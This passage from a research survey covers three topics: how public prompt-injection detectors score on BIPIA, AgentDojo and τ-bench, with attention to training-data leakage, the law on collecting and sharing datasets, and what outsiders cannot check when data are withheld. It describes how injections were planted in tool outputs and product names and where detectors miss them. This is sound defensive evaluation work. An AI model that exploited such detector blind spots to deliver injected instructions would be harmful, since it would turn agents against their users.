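Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, applied this check to detectors that others had released and compared the results with the detectors' performance. Developers of AI agents use such detectors to screen everything a tool returns, such as an email or a web page, before the agent reads it. Liu tested fifteen detectors on BIPIA, AgentDojo and τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline.

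AgentDojo and τ-bench both include the correct sequence of tool calls for each task. Liu ran these calls without a language model and recorded the tools' outputs, which were known to be harmless. For AgentDojo, Liu then planted attacks in the simulated data, ran the same calls again and labelled an output as injected if it had changed. An earlier attempt to label outputs by searching for the attack text had failed because AgentDojo reformats long text, so every output with one type of attack was labelled harmless. τ-bench has no built-in attacks, so Liu inserted instructions from InjecAgent, another public collection, into product names.

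The table gives the share of injections that five of the detectors caught, with the threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate on each benchmark:

| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench | Documentation mentions agent-style training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% | No |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% | Yes |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | Yes |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% | No |
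| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% | No |

PIGuard had the best result of all fifteen on BIPIA and one of the worst on AgentDojo. At its default threshold, it catches 73.1% of AgentDojo's attacks but also flags 20.0% of the harmless outputs. It gives the maximum score of 1.00 to a message that merely confirms a password change. To reduce false alarms to 1%, Liu had to set the threshold so high that almost every attack went undetected.

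The ranking of all fifteen detectors on BIPIA did not predict their ranking on AgentDojo. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.01. It was 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks, which is not statistically significant with so few detectors. The rankings by false-positive rate at the default threshold agreed much better, with a tau of 0.67.

Liu then searched PIGuard's published training data, after standardising spaces and capital letters, for the opening characters of every BIPIA attack and every harmless BIPIA text. The data contained 1,116 full BIPIA inputs, which were emails, tables and answers to coding questions, some with attacks inserted. BIPIA divides its attacks into a training half and a test half. PIGuard's data included 65 of the training half's 75 text attacks and 6 of its 50 code attacks, but none from the test half.

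The BIPIA result is legitimate by the usual standard, because the 95.1% covers only attacks from the test half. Including the training half raises it only to 97.9%. But the same people made both halves, and Liu inserted both into the same kinds of text. PIGuard's training data also contained 31% of BIPIA's harmless emails and 22% of its harmless code texts, and these stayed in the test. The score measures how well PIGuard detects new BIPIA attacks in BIPIA's format, though readers may interpret it more broadly. In 2025, Mozilla.ai compared nine open detectors on BIPIA's email and table tasks and concluded that PIGuard detects indirect injection effectively.

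PIGuard's training data included 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions, but only as short prompts, not inside a tool's output. In τ-bench, where every attack sits inside a tool's output, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the injections that used those 53 instructions and 55.8% of those that used the other nine. Training on the text of an attack apparently did not help PIGuard detect it when the surrounding text was different.

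This conclusion rests on only nine unseen instructions, each of which Liu used in several outputs. If PIGuard always treated the same instruction the same way, the 55.8% would have a margin of error of about 32 points either way. The comparison can rule out a very large advantage for familiar attacks, but not a moderate one.

Liu's explanation is that detectors work on inputs whose form resembles their training data. The best evidence is the Horizon-Labs detector. Its developers published the script that assembles its training data, and Liu found no BIPIA attack, AgentDojo template or InjecAgent instruction in the five most relevant sources. But the data contain many instructions planted in documents and tool outputs, and the detector did best on both agent benchmarks. Other detectors fit the explanation less well. Sheltron caught only 20.1% of the AgentDojo injections, although its documentation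 also mentions agent-style training data. Prompt Guard 2 caught 69.4%, and its documentation doesn't mention such data.

Liu could also use dates to rule out memorised test data in one case. The training data of Llama-3.1-8B, a general language model, end in December 2023, six months before AgentDojo's release. The model detected 55.3% of the AgentDojo injections when Liu gave it the user's request and asked whether the tool's output was meant to make the assistant do something else. The 95% interval runs from 26.6% to 75.2% because the threshold depends on a handful of harmless outputs with high scores. Liu also set every threshold on the same harmless outputs used for the test, which favours all the detectors.

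PIGuard and Horizon-Labs were the only two of the fifteen whose developers had published enough for Liu to search. Wolf Defender's training data, for example, are private. Wolf Defender caught 73.8% of the AgentDojo injections, and its documentation reports an evaluation on a benchmark built from AgentDojo's attacks, but outsiders cannot tell whether those attacks, or others made from the same templates, were in its training data.

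## Collecting data lawfully

Some developers keep their training data private by choice. Others may have gathered data that they have no right to pass on, a mistake that is hard to repair afterwards. A collector therefore has six questions to settle before the first download:

1. May the collector copy the item?
2. May the collector pass the copy on?
3. Do the terms of a website or programming interface forbid either?
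4. Does the item contain personal data?
5. Is it a crime merely to possess it?
6. If the item comes from an existing dataset, is the licence label accurate?

Answering yes to one legal question about a dataset doesn't settle the others. For example, a German university may be allowed to copy a photograph for research but not to put it online. The answers also differ between countries.

### The European exceptions for text and data mining

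Under EU law, copying a protected work generally requires the owner's permission or an exception. The exceptions that matter most for datasets cover text and data mining, which the EU's 2019 copyright directive defines as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to generate information, including patterns, trends and correlations. Szpunar (2026) sets out this definition for the EU's highest court in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*. The directive has two exceptions for text and data mining, and Germany has written both into its Copyright Act.

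| | Research exception (Article 3; section 60d in Germany) | General exception (Article 4; section 44b in Germany) |
|---|---|---|
| Who may copy | Research organisations, libraries, museums and archives | Anyone |
| Purpose | Scientific research | Any |
| Lawful access | Required | Required |
| Owner's opt-out | None | Possible; for online works it has to be machine-readable |
| Keeping the copies | Allowed for research, including checking results, under suitable security | Only as long as the mining requires |
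| Contract terms that forbid mining | Unenforceable | Can be binding |
| Computer programs | Not among the rights listed in the directive | Covered |

The leading case on how these rules apply to a dataset is Kneschke v. LAION. LAION, a non-profit association in Hamburg, built LAION-5B, a public collection of 5.85 billion image-text pairs. According to CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), a translation of a court press release, LAION started from an American dataset of image addresses and descriptions, downloaded each image, and used software to check whether it matched its description. LAION discarded poor matches and published the addresses and descriptions of the rest, without the images. In 2021, it downloaded a preview of a photograph by Robert Kneschke from the website of a picture agency, whose terms prohibited access by bots and similar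 programs. Kneschke sued to stop the copying.

The Hamburg appeal court ruled for LAION on 10 December 2025. Downloading the preview copied the photograph, so LAION needed a copyright exception, and the court held that two applied. Checking whether an image matches its description produces information, so the download was for text and data mining whether or not anyone later trained a model on the result.

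In its own summary, *KI und Urheberrecht* (2025), the Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht explains that building a dataset can itself count as applied research under the research exception if the work is methodical, verifiable and aimed at later knowledge. Commercial use of the finished dataset did not change this, because no private company had a decisive influence on LAION. heise online's *AI Training* reports that, under this exception, the photographer could neither opt out nor demand payment.

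A university that builds a test set of adversarial images in Germany can therefore rely on fairly strong legal authority for now. A company that sells a prompt filter has to use the general exception instead, which doesn't cover works whose rightsholders have opted out. A university working with such a company should avoid giving it control of the project or privileged access to the results.

LAION won on the general exception because of the form of the opt-out. The court accepted that the agency could opt out on the photographer's behalf, and Freshfields' *AI Training & Copyright Part 2* (2026) adds that an opt-out need not use the words "text and data mining". But a machine must be able to both read and interpret it. According to Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V*, the agency's ban was ordinary prose that had to be interpreted to establish that it covered mining, and the court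 was not persuaded that software could do this in 2021.

The same argument may not work today, since current language models interpret such terms easily. The appeal court left open what an opt-out now requires, and the answer affects a great deal of data. In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Longpre and colleagues examined the sources of C4, a large collection of web text. They found that robots.txt files, in which websites tell crawlers what they may fetch, fully closed off about 5% of the text, while terms of service restricted 45%.

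Picture creators object to the part of the ruling on research. photoscala's *OLG-Urteil im Fall LAION* (2026) reports their view that it removes the legal distinction between commercial and non-commercial mining, because companies can use what a non-profit has copied without permission. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion did use LAION's dataset. The objection is reasonable as a matter of policy, but whether copying is lawful depends on who makes the copies and for what purpose, so each company that downloads the images needs its own exception.

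The photographer appealed to the Federal Court of Justice, which had not ruled by 5 December 2026. At the hearing on 3 September, described in Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*, the presiding judge said that only the creation of the dataset was at issue and confirmed that the download was a copy. The photographer's lawyer argued that mining means evaluating large amounts of data, whereas LAION compared one image with one text at a time. That argument is difficult to make under the German statute, which refers to analysing "one or more" works. The EU definition omits those words, so the EU's Court of Justice might decide differently.

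The German judges in the LAION case may well refer the question. After the hearing, Preiss (2026) reported in *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* that they were poised to do so. A single news item, Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026), gives 17 December as the date of their decision. That decision could be a referral instead of a judgment.

In another case, already before the EU court, the Hungarian publisher Like Company sued Google over its generative AI chatbot, Gemini. In an opinion of 3 November 2026, Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the court, said that the general exception in principle covers copying works to train language models. Hannes Snellman's *AI And Copyright* (2026) lists the conditions, which include lawful access and the absence of a valid opt-out. The opinion doesn't bind the court, and its view on training carries less weight because Szpunar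 advised the judges not to answer the training questions at all, since nothing showed that Google had trained on the publisher's articles. He also warned that some views on hypothetical points were provisional. The court will rule in the coming months, according to Landauro and Foo's *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026).

The Munich Regional Court has been stricter about models than the Hamburg court was about datasets. In November 2025, in a case the music rights society GEMA brought against OpenAI, it held that the general exception covers copying to assemble training data, but not the memorisation of song lyrics in the trained model. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that, in a later case, the court found that the music generator Suno had no lawful access to songs it had taken from YouTube by circumventing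 download restrictions. A collector who gets round a paywall or a download lock is therefore likely to lose the protection of both exceptions.

### Copying in the United States and the United Kingdom

The United States has no specific exception for data mining, so collectors there rely on fair use. Section 107 of the Copyright Act lists four factors for deciding whether a use is fair: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. Courts weigh these factors case by case, so a collector can't know in advance whether a use is fair.

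On 29 September 2026, in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS, the Third Circuit issued the first appeal ruling on fair use in AI training, holding that ROSS's use was not fair. ROSS had built a search engine for legal research using about 25,000 memoranda, whose questions a contractor had written from headnotes, the short case summaries in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database. The product did the same job as Westlaw and competed with it directly. It also did not need the headnotes, because the court opinions they summarise were free to copy. National Law Review's *Headnote to Self* notes that the court called the matter an ordinary copyright case and left questions about generative AI open.

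A set of adversarially altered photographs for testing classifiers would probably fare better under the purpose factor of fair use, since nobody buys it to look at the pictures. The outcome on market harm is less certain. Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026) explains that the Third Circuit also counted damage to a potential market for licensing training data, so picture agencies could argue that they lost licensing fees. A researcher who could have used openly licensed photographs would also have to explain why the others were necessary.

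How a copy was obtained can also affect whether its use is fair. In Bartz v. Anthropic (2025), Legal 500 reports, a California trial judge ruled that training a language model on books Anthropic had obtained legally was fair use, but that using pirated books to stock a central library was not. The parties later settled. Another California judge found fair use in Kadrey v. Meta, but warned that large numbers of competing AI-generated works could change the result in a case with better evidence. According to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026), the law on generative models was still unsettled on 5 November 2026.

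In the United Kingdom, a copyright exception in section 29A of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 lets a person with lawful access to a work copy it for computational analysis, but only for non-commercial research and normally with an acknowledgement of the source. A contract cannot remove this right. The researcher infringes copyright by transferring the copy to anyone else without the copyright owner's permission. Read literally, this rule covers transfers to a colleague at another university who wants to repeat the experiment.

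UK courts have not decided whether training on unlicensed works in the UK is lawful under these rules. In Getty Images v. Stability AI, Getty dropped its claim about training during the trial, for lack of evidence that the training took place in the UK. The High Court held in November 2025 that the weights of an image generator, the numbers it learns in training, do not store the protected pictures. Mondaq's *AI And Copyright* contrasts this with the Munich ruling against OpenAI, which found that memorised lyrics were stored in the model. The Getty judgment is therefore more useful to someone who distributes a trained defence than to someone who collects its training data.

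### Passing copies on, and the terms of sites and interfaces

The European exceptions for text and data mining permit reproduction but not publication, which is a separate right of the owner. Section 60d of the German Copyright Act lets a non-commercial research organisation share copies with a defined group for joint research, and with individual outsiders who check the quality of the research. Peer reviewers could therefore inspect a test set that the public cannot download.

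LAION published the web addresses of photographs instead of the photographs themselves. Users therefore do the copying, and each needs a legal basis for it in their own country. ImageNet, an older collection, provides the image files to people who agree to use them only for non-commercial research and education. Its operators state that they do not own the copyright in the images. Testing a commercial product on ImageNet may breach its terms of use.

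Contract terms can forbid what copyright law allows. In Ryanair v. PR Aviation (2015), the EU court held that the owner of a database without copyright or database protection may still restrict its use by contract. The 2019 directive overrides contracts that block data mining for research under Article 3, but has no such rule for the general exception in Article 4. A company that accepts a website's terms and then relies on Article 4 can therefore face a claim for breach of contract.

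US courts have disagreed about scraping. In hiQ v. LinkedIn, a federal appeals court found in 2022 that collecting public profiles probably did not break the federal computer-crime statute, but the trial court later held that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. In X v. Bright Data (2024), another judge dismissed contract claims over the scraping of public posts because the claims conflicted with federal copyright law. The fact that data is public is therefore not a good enough reason to ignore a site's terms.

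Researchers studying language models can often collect data only through the provider's API. Many providers' terms prohibit attempts to bypass safeguards, which is what a jailbreak experiment does. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre and colleagues (2024) asked companies to promise not to sue or suspend good-faith researchers, since the existing programmes for outside testers covered only some of these researchers. In the same year, the US Copyright Office recommended against exempting such research from the law on breaking digital locks. It found that the obstacles researchers described came mainly from providers' terms and account rules, which an exemption would not change. Written permission is the safest solution, and it should state that the researchers may publish unfavourable results.

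### Malware, where the harmless files cause the trouble

Both malicious and harmless files can be hard to share for malware research, as Anderson and Roth explained in 2018. Websites such as VirusShare distribute malicious programs, but copyright often prevents anyone from sharing harmless ones. Commercial services such as VirusTotal supply both kinds to paying customers but prohibit them from passing the files on. Anderson and Roth also worried about liability if they released live malware to readers who did not know how to isolate it. They published features extracted from the files, with hashes to identify them.

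EMBER2024, released seven years after the original EMBER dataset, still could not include the harmless files themselves, because ordinary software is protected by copyright. Better methods of disarming malware do not remove this obstacle. For example, SOREL-20M, which the security companies Sophos and ReversingLabs released in 2020, includes about 10 million malicious files, altered so that they will not run, but only features and labels for the harmless ones.

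The six questions give different answers for the two kinds of file:

| Question | Malicious program | Harmless commercial program |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Its author may hold copyright but rarely enforces it | EU: general exception, unless the owner opts out. UK: non-commercial research. US: fair use, case by case |
| Passing on | Common in practice | Usually infringes copyright without a licence |
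| Terms | VirusTotal forbids redistribution | VirusTotal forbids redistribution |
| Personal data | Possible, such as a user name in a file path | Possible, above all in documents |
| Possession | Generally lawful for research; intent matters | Lawful |
| Licence label | Covers only what the dataset's maker owns | Covers only what the dataset's maker owns |

In the EU rules on copying, Article 4 mentions the directive that protects computer programs, but Article 3 does not. On the wording alone, a university that mines commercial software is therefore in the same position as a company and has to respect machine-readable opt-outs.

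Criminal law focuses on purpose. In the UK, section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to supply a program believing it is likely to be used to commit a computer crime. Section 202c of Germany's Criminal Code punishes preparing such a crime by obtaining or distributing software made for it, but the Federal Constitutional Court held in 2009 that the section does not apply to experts who use such tools for legitimate testing. A researcher who posts working malware for anyone to download is at greater legal risk than one who sends it to a known laboratory.

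Researchers can avoid the copyright problem by using only open-source programs as harmless examples, since their licences allow redistribution if the collector meets the conditions. But if all the harmless programs are open source and the malicious ones are not, a detector can learn to recognise open-source software instead of malware, just as Arp and colleagues' classifiers learned to recognise an app store. Researchers who use only open-source examples should also test the detector privately on commercial programs and report the false-positive rate for those programs separately.

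### Personal data in conversations, contests and faces

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, including information that the person has made public. This includes names in a jailbreak prompt, information about the sender of an email in a harmless test set, and information about a patient in a PDF that someone uploaded to a virus scanner.

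The GDPR applies to research but relaxes some duties for it. A collector still needs a legal ground under Article 6, such as consent, a public university's task in the public interest, or a legitimate interest that outweighs those of the people concerned. Researchers may reuse data that somebody collected for another purpose and keep them longer. They need not notify each person if that would take disproportionate effort, and may refuse to erase data if erasure would seriously impair the research. In return, Article 89 requires safeguards, such as collecting no more than necessary and replacing names with codes. Article 9 sets stricter rules for data on health, sexuality and political opinions, and for biometric data used to identify people. The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025, so collectors should check the current text before relying on these provisions.

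The UK has kept a law similar to the EU's GDPR, and its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes clear that commercial research can count as scientific. The United States has no general federal privacy statute, though some states have their own privacy laws. Federally funded research on people usually needs review by an ethics board.

Logged conversations are valuable because they contain attacks that people really tried. *WildChat* (2024) gathered a million conversations by offering free access to ChatGPT to people who explicitly agreed to the collection. Explicit agreement is a better basis than a clause in the terms of service, but users cannot consent for other people, such as a colleague whose email they paste in. In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2024) found personal details in 48% of the translation requests they examined from WildChat and 16% of the code-editing requests.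 They also found that software for detecting names and numbers misses sensitive subjects, such as a user's drug habits, so automatic redaction alone is inadequate before a release.

Entries in attack competitions are easier to handle because entrants know they are taking part in a test, and their prompts seldom concern their private lives. *HackAPrompt* (2023) collected more than 600,000 prompts through such a competition. Before the contest, organisers should announce that they will publish the entries, which licence they will use and whether they will include user names. They should also explain that withdrawing an entry later will not remove copies that others have already downloaded.

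Consent is often missing altogether from older data. Fomin's harmless prompts included Enron's emails, which employees wrote without any idea that a US regulator would publish them in 2003. Collections of faces, which researchers need for testing attacks on face recognition, have caused more trouble. Microsoft withdrew MS-Celeb-1M, with about 10 million pictures of some 100,000 people, in 2019. Duke University withdrew its surveillance footage of more than 2,000 people on campus in the same year, after admitting that the filming and the release had departed from what its ethics board approved. The University of Washington later took down MegaFace, built from photographs on Flickr. (The makers of 80 Million Tiny Images withdrew theirs in 2020 for a different reason, offensive labels.)

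People who only download such data can also be sued. Illinois requires written consent before a company collects a person's face geometry. Two Illinois residents sued Microsoft and Amazon in 2020 for downloading *Diversity in Faces*, a dataset that IBM had compiled. The companies won in 2022 because the relevant conduct had not taken place mainly in Illinois, a defense that would probably not help a laboratory in Chicago.

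### Images that are illegal to possess

The usual distinction between collecting and publishing data does not apply to sexual abuse images of children. Possession is a crime in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and throughout the EU, and a research purpose is not a general defence. US federal law offers a defence to a person who had fewer than three such images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police. A crawler that downloads millions of pictures can collect three or more without anyone noticing.

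In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained 3,226 entries pointing to suspected child sexual abuse images. He compared the linked images with databases of hashes of known abuse images, used classifiers to find further candidates, and verified matches with help from the Canadian Centre for Child Protection. LAION's files contained only links, but anyone who had downloaded the images in bulk probably possessed illegal material. LAION took the dataset offline. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version, having found and removed 2,236 links with help from child-protection organisations. The two counts differ because some of the links in the Stanford report had already gone dead and LAION used additional lists of known material.

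NudeNet is a collection of more than 700,000 images for training software to detect nudity. Researchers use a detector trained on it to judge whether attacks on image generators have succeeded. In October 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection reported that the collection included more than 120 images of known or identified victims. It found more than 250 academic works that had cited or used NudeNet. In a sample of 50 works, 13 had used the images themselves and 29 had used the detector or model. Academic Torrents, a site for sharing research data, had hosted the collection since 2019 and removed it at the centre's request.

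Anyone collecting images from the open web should arrange hash matching with a child-protection organisation before crawling. Hash lists catch only known images, so filtering cannot eliminate the risk in material from pornographic sites. Staff who find suspected child sexual abuse images should stop, restrict access and report them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the US, the Internet Watch Foundation in the UK or Cybertip.ca in Canada. They should not examine the images or send them to colleagues for a second opinion. The hotline or the police can advise on what to delete and when.

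### Licence labels

Many collectors take existing datasets from a site such as Hugging Face instead of crawling, and trust the licence label. Common labels such as "MIT" and "Apache 2.0" allow almost any use, but the person who uploaded the data may have guessed the licence or may own only part of the dataset. EMBER2024's Apache licence, for instance, allows anyone to reuse the features and code, but gives no right to distribute the Windows programs the features came from. Likewise, an "MIT" label on jailbreak prompts copied from a forum gives no right to reuse any prompt long and original enough for copyright.

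In *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2023) traced more than 1,800 text datasets to their origins and compared the licences they found with those listed on popular hosting sites. They found licence omission rates above 70% and error rates above 50% on the sites, which often listed a more permissive licence than the creators had chosen.

Permissive licences usually require anyone who passes a work on to include the licence text and the copyright notice. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt and colleagues (2026) audited 3,338 permissively labelled datasets on Hugging Face, along with models trained on them and applications built on those models. Only 3.5% of the datasets, or about 117, included the full licence text, and 2.3% had both the text and a copyright notice. Of the models trained on datasets with complete notices, 27.6% preserved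 those notices.

These figures measure missing paperwork, which does not prove infringement. The conditions bind people who redistribute somebody else's work, so owners who publish their own data with only an "MIT" label do not break them, although they leave users with weaker evidence of what they permitted. It is also uncertain whether a trained model counts as a copy of its training data, and the Munich and London courts disagree on this point. If it does not, the model's developer may have had no notice to preserve.

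*From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025), an earlier study by the same group, compared the declared licences of 364,000 datasets, 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects to see whether restrictions were kept on reuse. In 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application, the application's permissive licence dropped restrictive clauses that the model's licence contained. This is stronger evidence of a problem than a missing text file, because a user who reads only the application's licence would believe that a forbidden use is allowed. The study compared only declared licences, so it cannot show how many developers had separate permission or how many licences were wrongly declared at the start.

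Defences for language models are especially exposed to licensing problems because their developers often merge datasets. Fomin's experiments combined 18. If one source forbids commercial use, a permissive label on the merged dataset does not remove that restriction, and a company that trains a filter on the data may later have to find and delete that source. Developers can keep this possible by recording the source and download date of every item and saving a copy of its licence. If a source has a licence label but no licence text, a short message to its creators may clarify the terms, and developers should add the reply to the record.

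## What cannot be checked when the data are undisclosed

Data are undisclosed if outsiders can't obtain them and the published description isn't detailed enough to rebuild them. Copyright, privacy and contracts often give researchers a good reason to withhold data, but outsiders lose the same checks whatever the reason. A study can use both disclosed and undisclosed data, for example when developers test a filter on a public benchmark but keep its training prompts private.

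### Five checks that need data

| Check | What an outsider needs |
|---|---|
| Rerun the reported result | Test data with labels, the trained defence, the attack code |
| Try a stronger attack on the same cases | Test data with labels, the trained defence |
| Retrain the defence | Training data, training code and settings |
| Search for leakage | Training and test data, or hashes of both to find exact copies only |
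| Separate the effect of the method from that of the data | Training data, or code that others can run on public data |

Rerunning an experiment on the original data exposes mistakes such as a wrong label file or a bug in the scoring code. A test on other data can't expose them, because anyone would expect a somewhat different score. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, changing only the images lowered the best classifier's score by 26 points.

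Outsiders also need the original data to test whether a stronger attack would lower the reported result. Suppose developers report 70% accuracy under attack on private images, and an outsider with a new attack measures 45% on public ones. The new attack may be stronger, or the public images may be harder. If the outsider had the original images, every additional error the new attack caused would lower the published figure, and the developers couldn't attribute the drop to the choice of images.

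Outsiders with access to a defence can still show that it is weak, for example by finding an attack that gets most of their own harmful requests past a public filter. But without the undisclosed data, they can't correct the figure the developers reported.

A result can depend partly on chance, as Abad and colleagues found for many of the backdoor defences they tested. Only people with the training data can retrain the model to measure how much, or test whether a defence still works without one of its components.

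Leakage is hard to rule out because even a small amount can raise a model's score. The estimate based on Uesato and colleagues' CIFAR-10 example is that leaking about 4% of the test images could add two points to robust accuracy, and readers can't exclude this when a paper's training data are closed. Readers often can't exclude leakage in prompt-injection detectors either, since Liu could search the training data of only two out of fifteen.

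The last check concerns credit. Imagine that an old method trained on public data has a robust accuracy of 50%, and that a new method trained on private data has 58%:

| | Public training data | Private training data |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 50% | Unknown |
| New method | Unknown | 58% |

Suppose an old method scores 50% when trained on public data, and a new method scores 58% when trained on private data. The eight-point gain could come entirely from the method or entirely from the data. If the developers release their code, outsiders can train the new method on the public data. If it scores 51%, the method adds only one point there. The other seven would come from the private data, or from an effect that appears only when the new method is trained on the private data. To tell these apart, someone has to train the old method on the private data, and only the developers can do that.

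Anderson and Roth had all the data they needed to compare two malware classifiers. They trained MalConv, a neural network that reads whole program files, on the files behind the first EMBER dataset, and a simpler classifier on features extracted from those files. With the false-positive rate held below 1%, MalConv caught 97.3% of the malware and the simpler classifier caught 98.2%. Better training data can't explain this gap, because both models learned from the same files, but differences in training might, since the researchers lacked the memory to train MalConv with its developers' usual settings. Outsiders can repeat the experiment for the simpler classifier with EMBER alone, but for MalConv they first have to obtain the original files, using the published hashes.

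### PE-Miner and the Adobe classifier

Anderson and Roth describe two earlier malware detectors whose data were not all published. One, PE-Miner, was meant to catch more than 99% of malicious Windows programs with a false-positive rate below 1%, about as fast as the antivirus scanners of the time. It used 15,925 malicious files from two collections and 1,447 harmless files from the operating system. The harmless files were never published, and many of the detector's 189 features were kept secret, some under a non-disclosure agreement.

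Many later papers cited PE-Miner as one of the first fast and accurate malware detectors that did not rely on signatures, the fixed patterns that antivirus products look for. But according to Anderson and Roth, the lack of a public dataset prevented any real comparison with it. The unreleased files made up only 8% of the dataset. About 60% of the dataset came from VX Heaven, a site that shared malware freely, so outsiders could have obtained much of the malware.

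The small set of harmless files most needed checking. If the false-positive rate of below 1% was measured on those 1,447 files, it means at most 14 false alarms, which is a small basis for a claim about all harmless software. Because the files came from the operating system, PE-Miner may also have learned to recognise operating-system files rather than harmless software in general. Outsiders could not test this without the files and the full list of features.

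Adobe also withheld its training data, but it released the finished classifier, a decision tree that uses only seven features of a file, such as the number of sections and the size of the list of exported functions. Anderson and Roth could therefore run it on the first EMBER's test set of 100,000 malicious and 100,000 harmless files. It wrongly flagged 53% of the harmless files and missed 8% of the malicious ones:

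> Malicious files caught: 92,000
>
> False alarms: 53,000
>
> Precision: 92,000 ÷ 145,000 ≈ 63%

The background section of their paper also mentions low detection rates, and readers who stop there will conclude that the classifier caught little malware. The results section contradicts this, because a detector that misses 8% catches 92%. Its failure was the false alarms. (The first EMBER's malware was easy to catch, however.)

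This pattern of errors fits the suggestion that the classifier had learned to tell Windows files from other files. A detector that treats everything unlike Windows as malicious would catch most malware but also flag much ordinary software. Anderson and Roth write that the result seems to support the suggestion, but leave open whether biased data, outdated data or both caused the errors. The class balance may also have contributed, because Adobe's data had about six malicious files for every harmless one, and such an imbalance can make a classifier flag too many harmless files.

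Outsiders can investigate part of this without Adobe's data. They could run the classifier on harmless Windows components and on harmless programs from other companies, all from the same year. A much higher false-positive rate for the other companies' programs would support the Windows explanation. Confirming it would require the original training set, because someone would have to add more varied harmless files to that set and retrain the classifier.

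A third dataset from the same period shows that published data can support research despite obvious gaps. In 2015, Microsoft ran a public competition with about 20,000 malicious files from nine families. The dataset contained no harmless files, and many of its features came from one commercial analysis tool, but more than 50 papers and theses had cited it by the time Anderson and Roth wrote.

### How much data security researchers share

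Crowder and colleagues measured how common such gaps are. They reviewed 3,840 papers published between 2019 and 2023 at seven conferences on computer security, internet measurement and usable security. In 948 of these, creating a dataset was one of the main contributions. Two raters then tried to open and understand the data.

| Stage | Papers | Share of the 948 |
|---|---|---|
| Created a dataset as a main contribution | 948 | 100% |
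| Stated that the data were public | 287 | 30% |
| Data accessible, at least in part | 265 | 28% |
| Data understandable with the help of the paper | About 223 | 24% |
| Data understandable without the paper | About 106 | 11% |

Of the 683 papers without accessible data, 573 (60% of all 948 papers) had no statement about availability. Another 88 had some other statement, for example that the data would be available later or on request. Only 22 stated that their data were public when they were not. The most common reason was that the link worked but led to a repository or website that did not contain the data.

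Newer evidence also suggests that broken links are a minor problem at the leading conferences. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), a study of research code from four security conferences between 2023 and 2025, reports that only 24 of 1,916 attempts to download papers' supporting material failed. But the downloaded material may not include the data, and 504 of the 1,892 packages collected contained no source code.

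Even accessible datasets can be hard to use. The raters could not understand 16% of them even with the paper, and needed the paper to understand another 44%. The usual cause was poor documentation, such as abbreviated column headings without a key, or thousands of files with no explanation of their names. Among the datasets from quantitative security papers, a quarter had thorough documentation and 22% had none. Some repositories had a description file that still read "TODO" after several years.

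Crowder and colleagues also counted how often other papers had used the 92 accessible datasets whose own papers had at least 20 citations. Researchers had never reused 41% of them, and the median for the rest was two uses. Tranco, a regularly updated ranking of popular websites, had 499 uses, while the next most used dataset had 42. Of three collections of program files, the kind of data closest to malware research, one had 11 uses and another had none.

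Publishing a dataset can be worthwhile even if nobody reuses it, because the data can still settle a dispute about the paper they came from. The study counted uses in new research, not attempts to check the original result, so its low reuse figures do not show how useful the data are for checking. Some data also age quickly. Each of the nine datasets of internet traffic had at most one reuse, probably because researchers who study current traffic prefer to collect their own.

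The documentation of even popular datasets leaves important questions open. Crowder and colleagues tried to answer the questions in *Datasheets for Datasets*, except those that apply only to data about people, for the ten most reused datasets in their study. They could always answer the questions about why the dataset exists and how to get it. They had the most difficulty with the five questions about suitable and unsuitable uses, and could answer only one of them for six of the ten datasets. Questions about maintenance often had no answer either, especially for data collected only once. Many authors also failed to mention known errors, missing information or ethical concerns.

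CIFAR-10 and MNIST had similar gaps, so these omissions don't stop people from using a dataset. Authors also can't describe errors they don't know about. But readers need the information on errors and unsuitable uses to judge whether a robustness claim goes further than the data allow.

These figures are only indirect evidence about adversarial machine learning. The study covers computer security broadly, including 334 papers based on surveys, interviews and similar methods. It also leaves out datasets that researchers built only to train or test a tool in the same paper, unless they presented the dataset as a contribution. Many papers on defences use such datasets, which researchers have less reason to publish, so the share of accessible data could be lower for defences. The share could also have risen since 2023, because the new conference rules on sharing came after the study's data collection.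 The study counts only data that a paper links to, so some of the 683 missing datasets may be available on request or elsewhere.

### Obstacles other than missing data

Published data don't guarantee that outsiders can repeat an experiment. For *AutoAdvExBench*, a test of whether AI agents can break image defences, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) wanted a large set of defences. They searched almost all the papers posted to a large preprint site over ten years and selected 211 defences that had public code and differed enough from one another. After a few hours' work on each, they had reproduced the defences from only 46 papers, or 22%.

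Most failures in the study were due to outdated software libraries, or to missing instructions for installing the code or training the model. Missing data are not among the causes listed, probably because image researchers mostly use public collections such as CIFAR-10. The study stresses that a failure does not mean the tested paper is wrong, since in many cases the researchers attempting the reproduction could not set up a suitable software environment.

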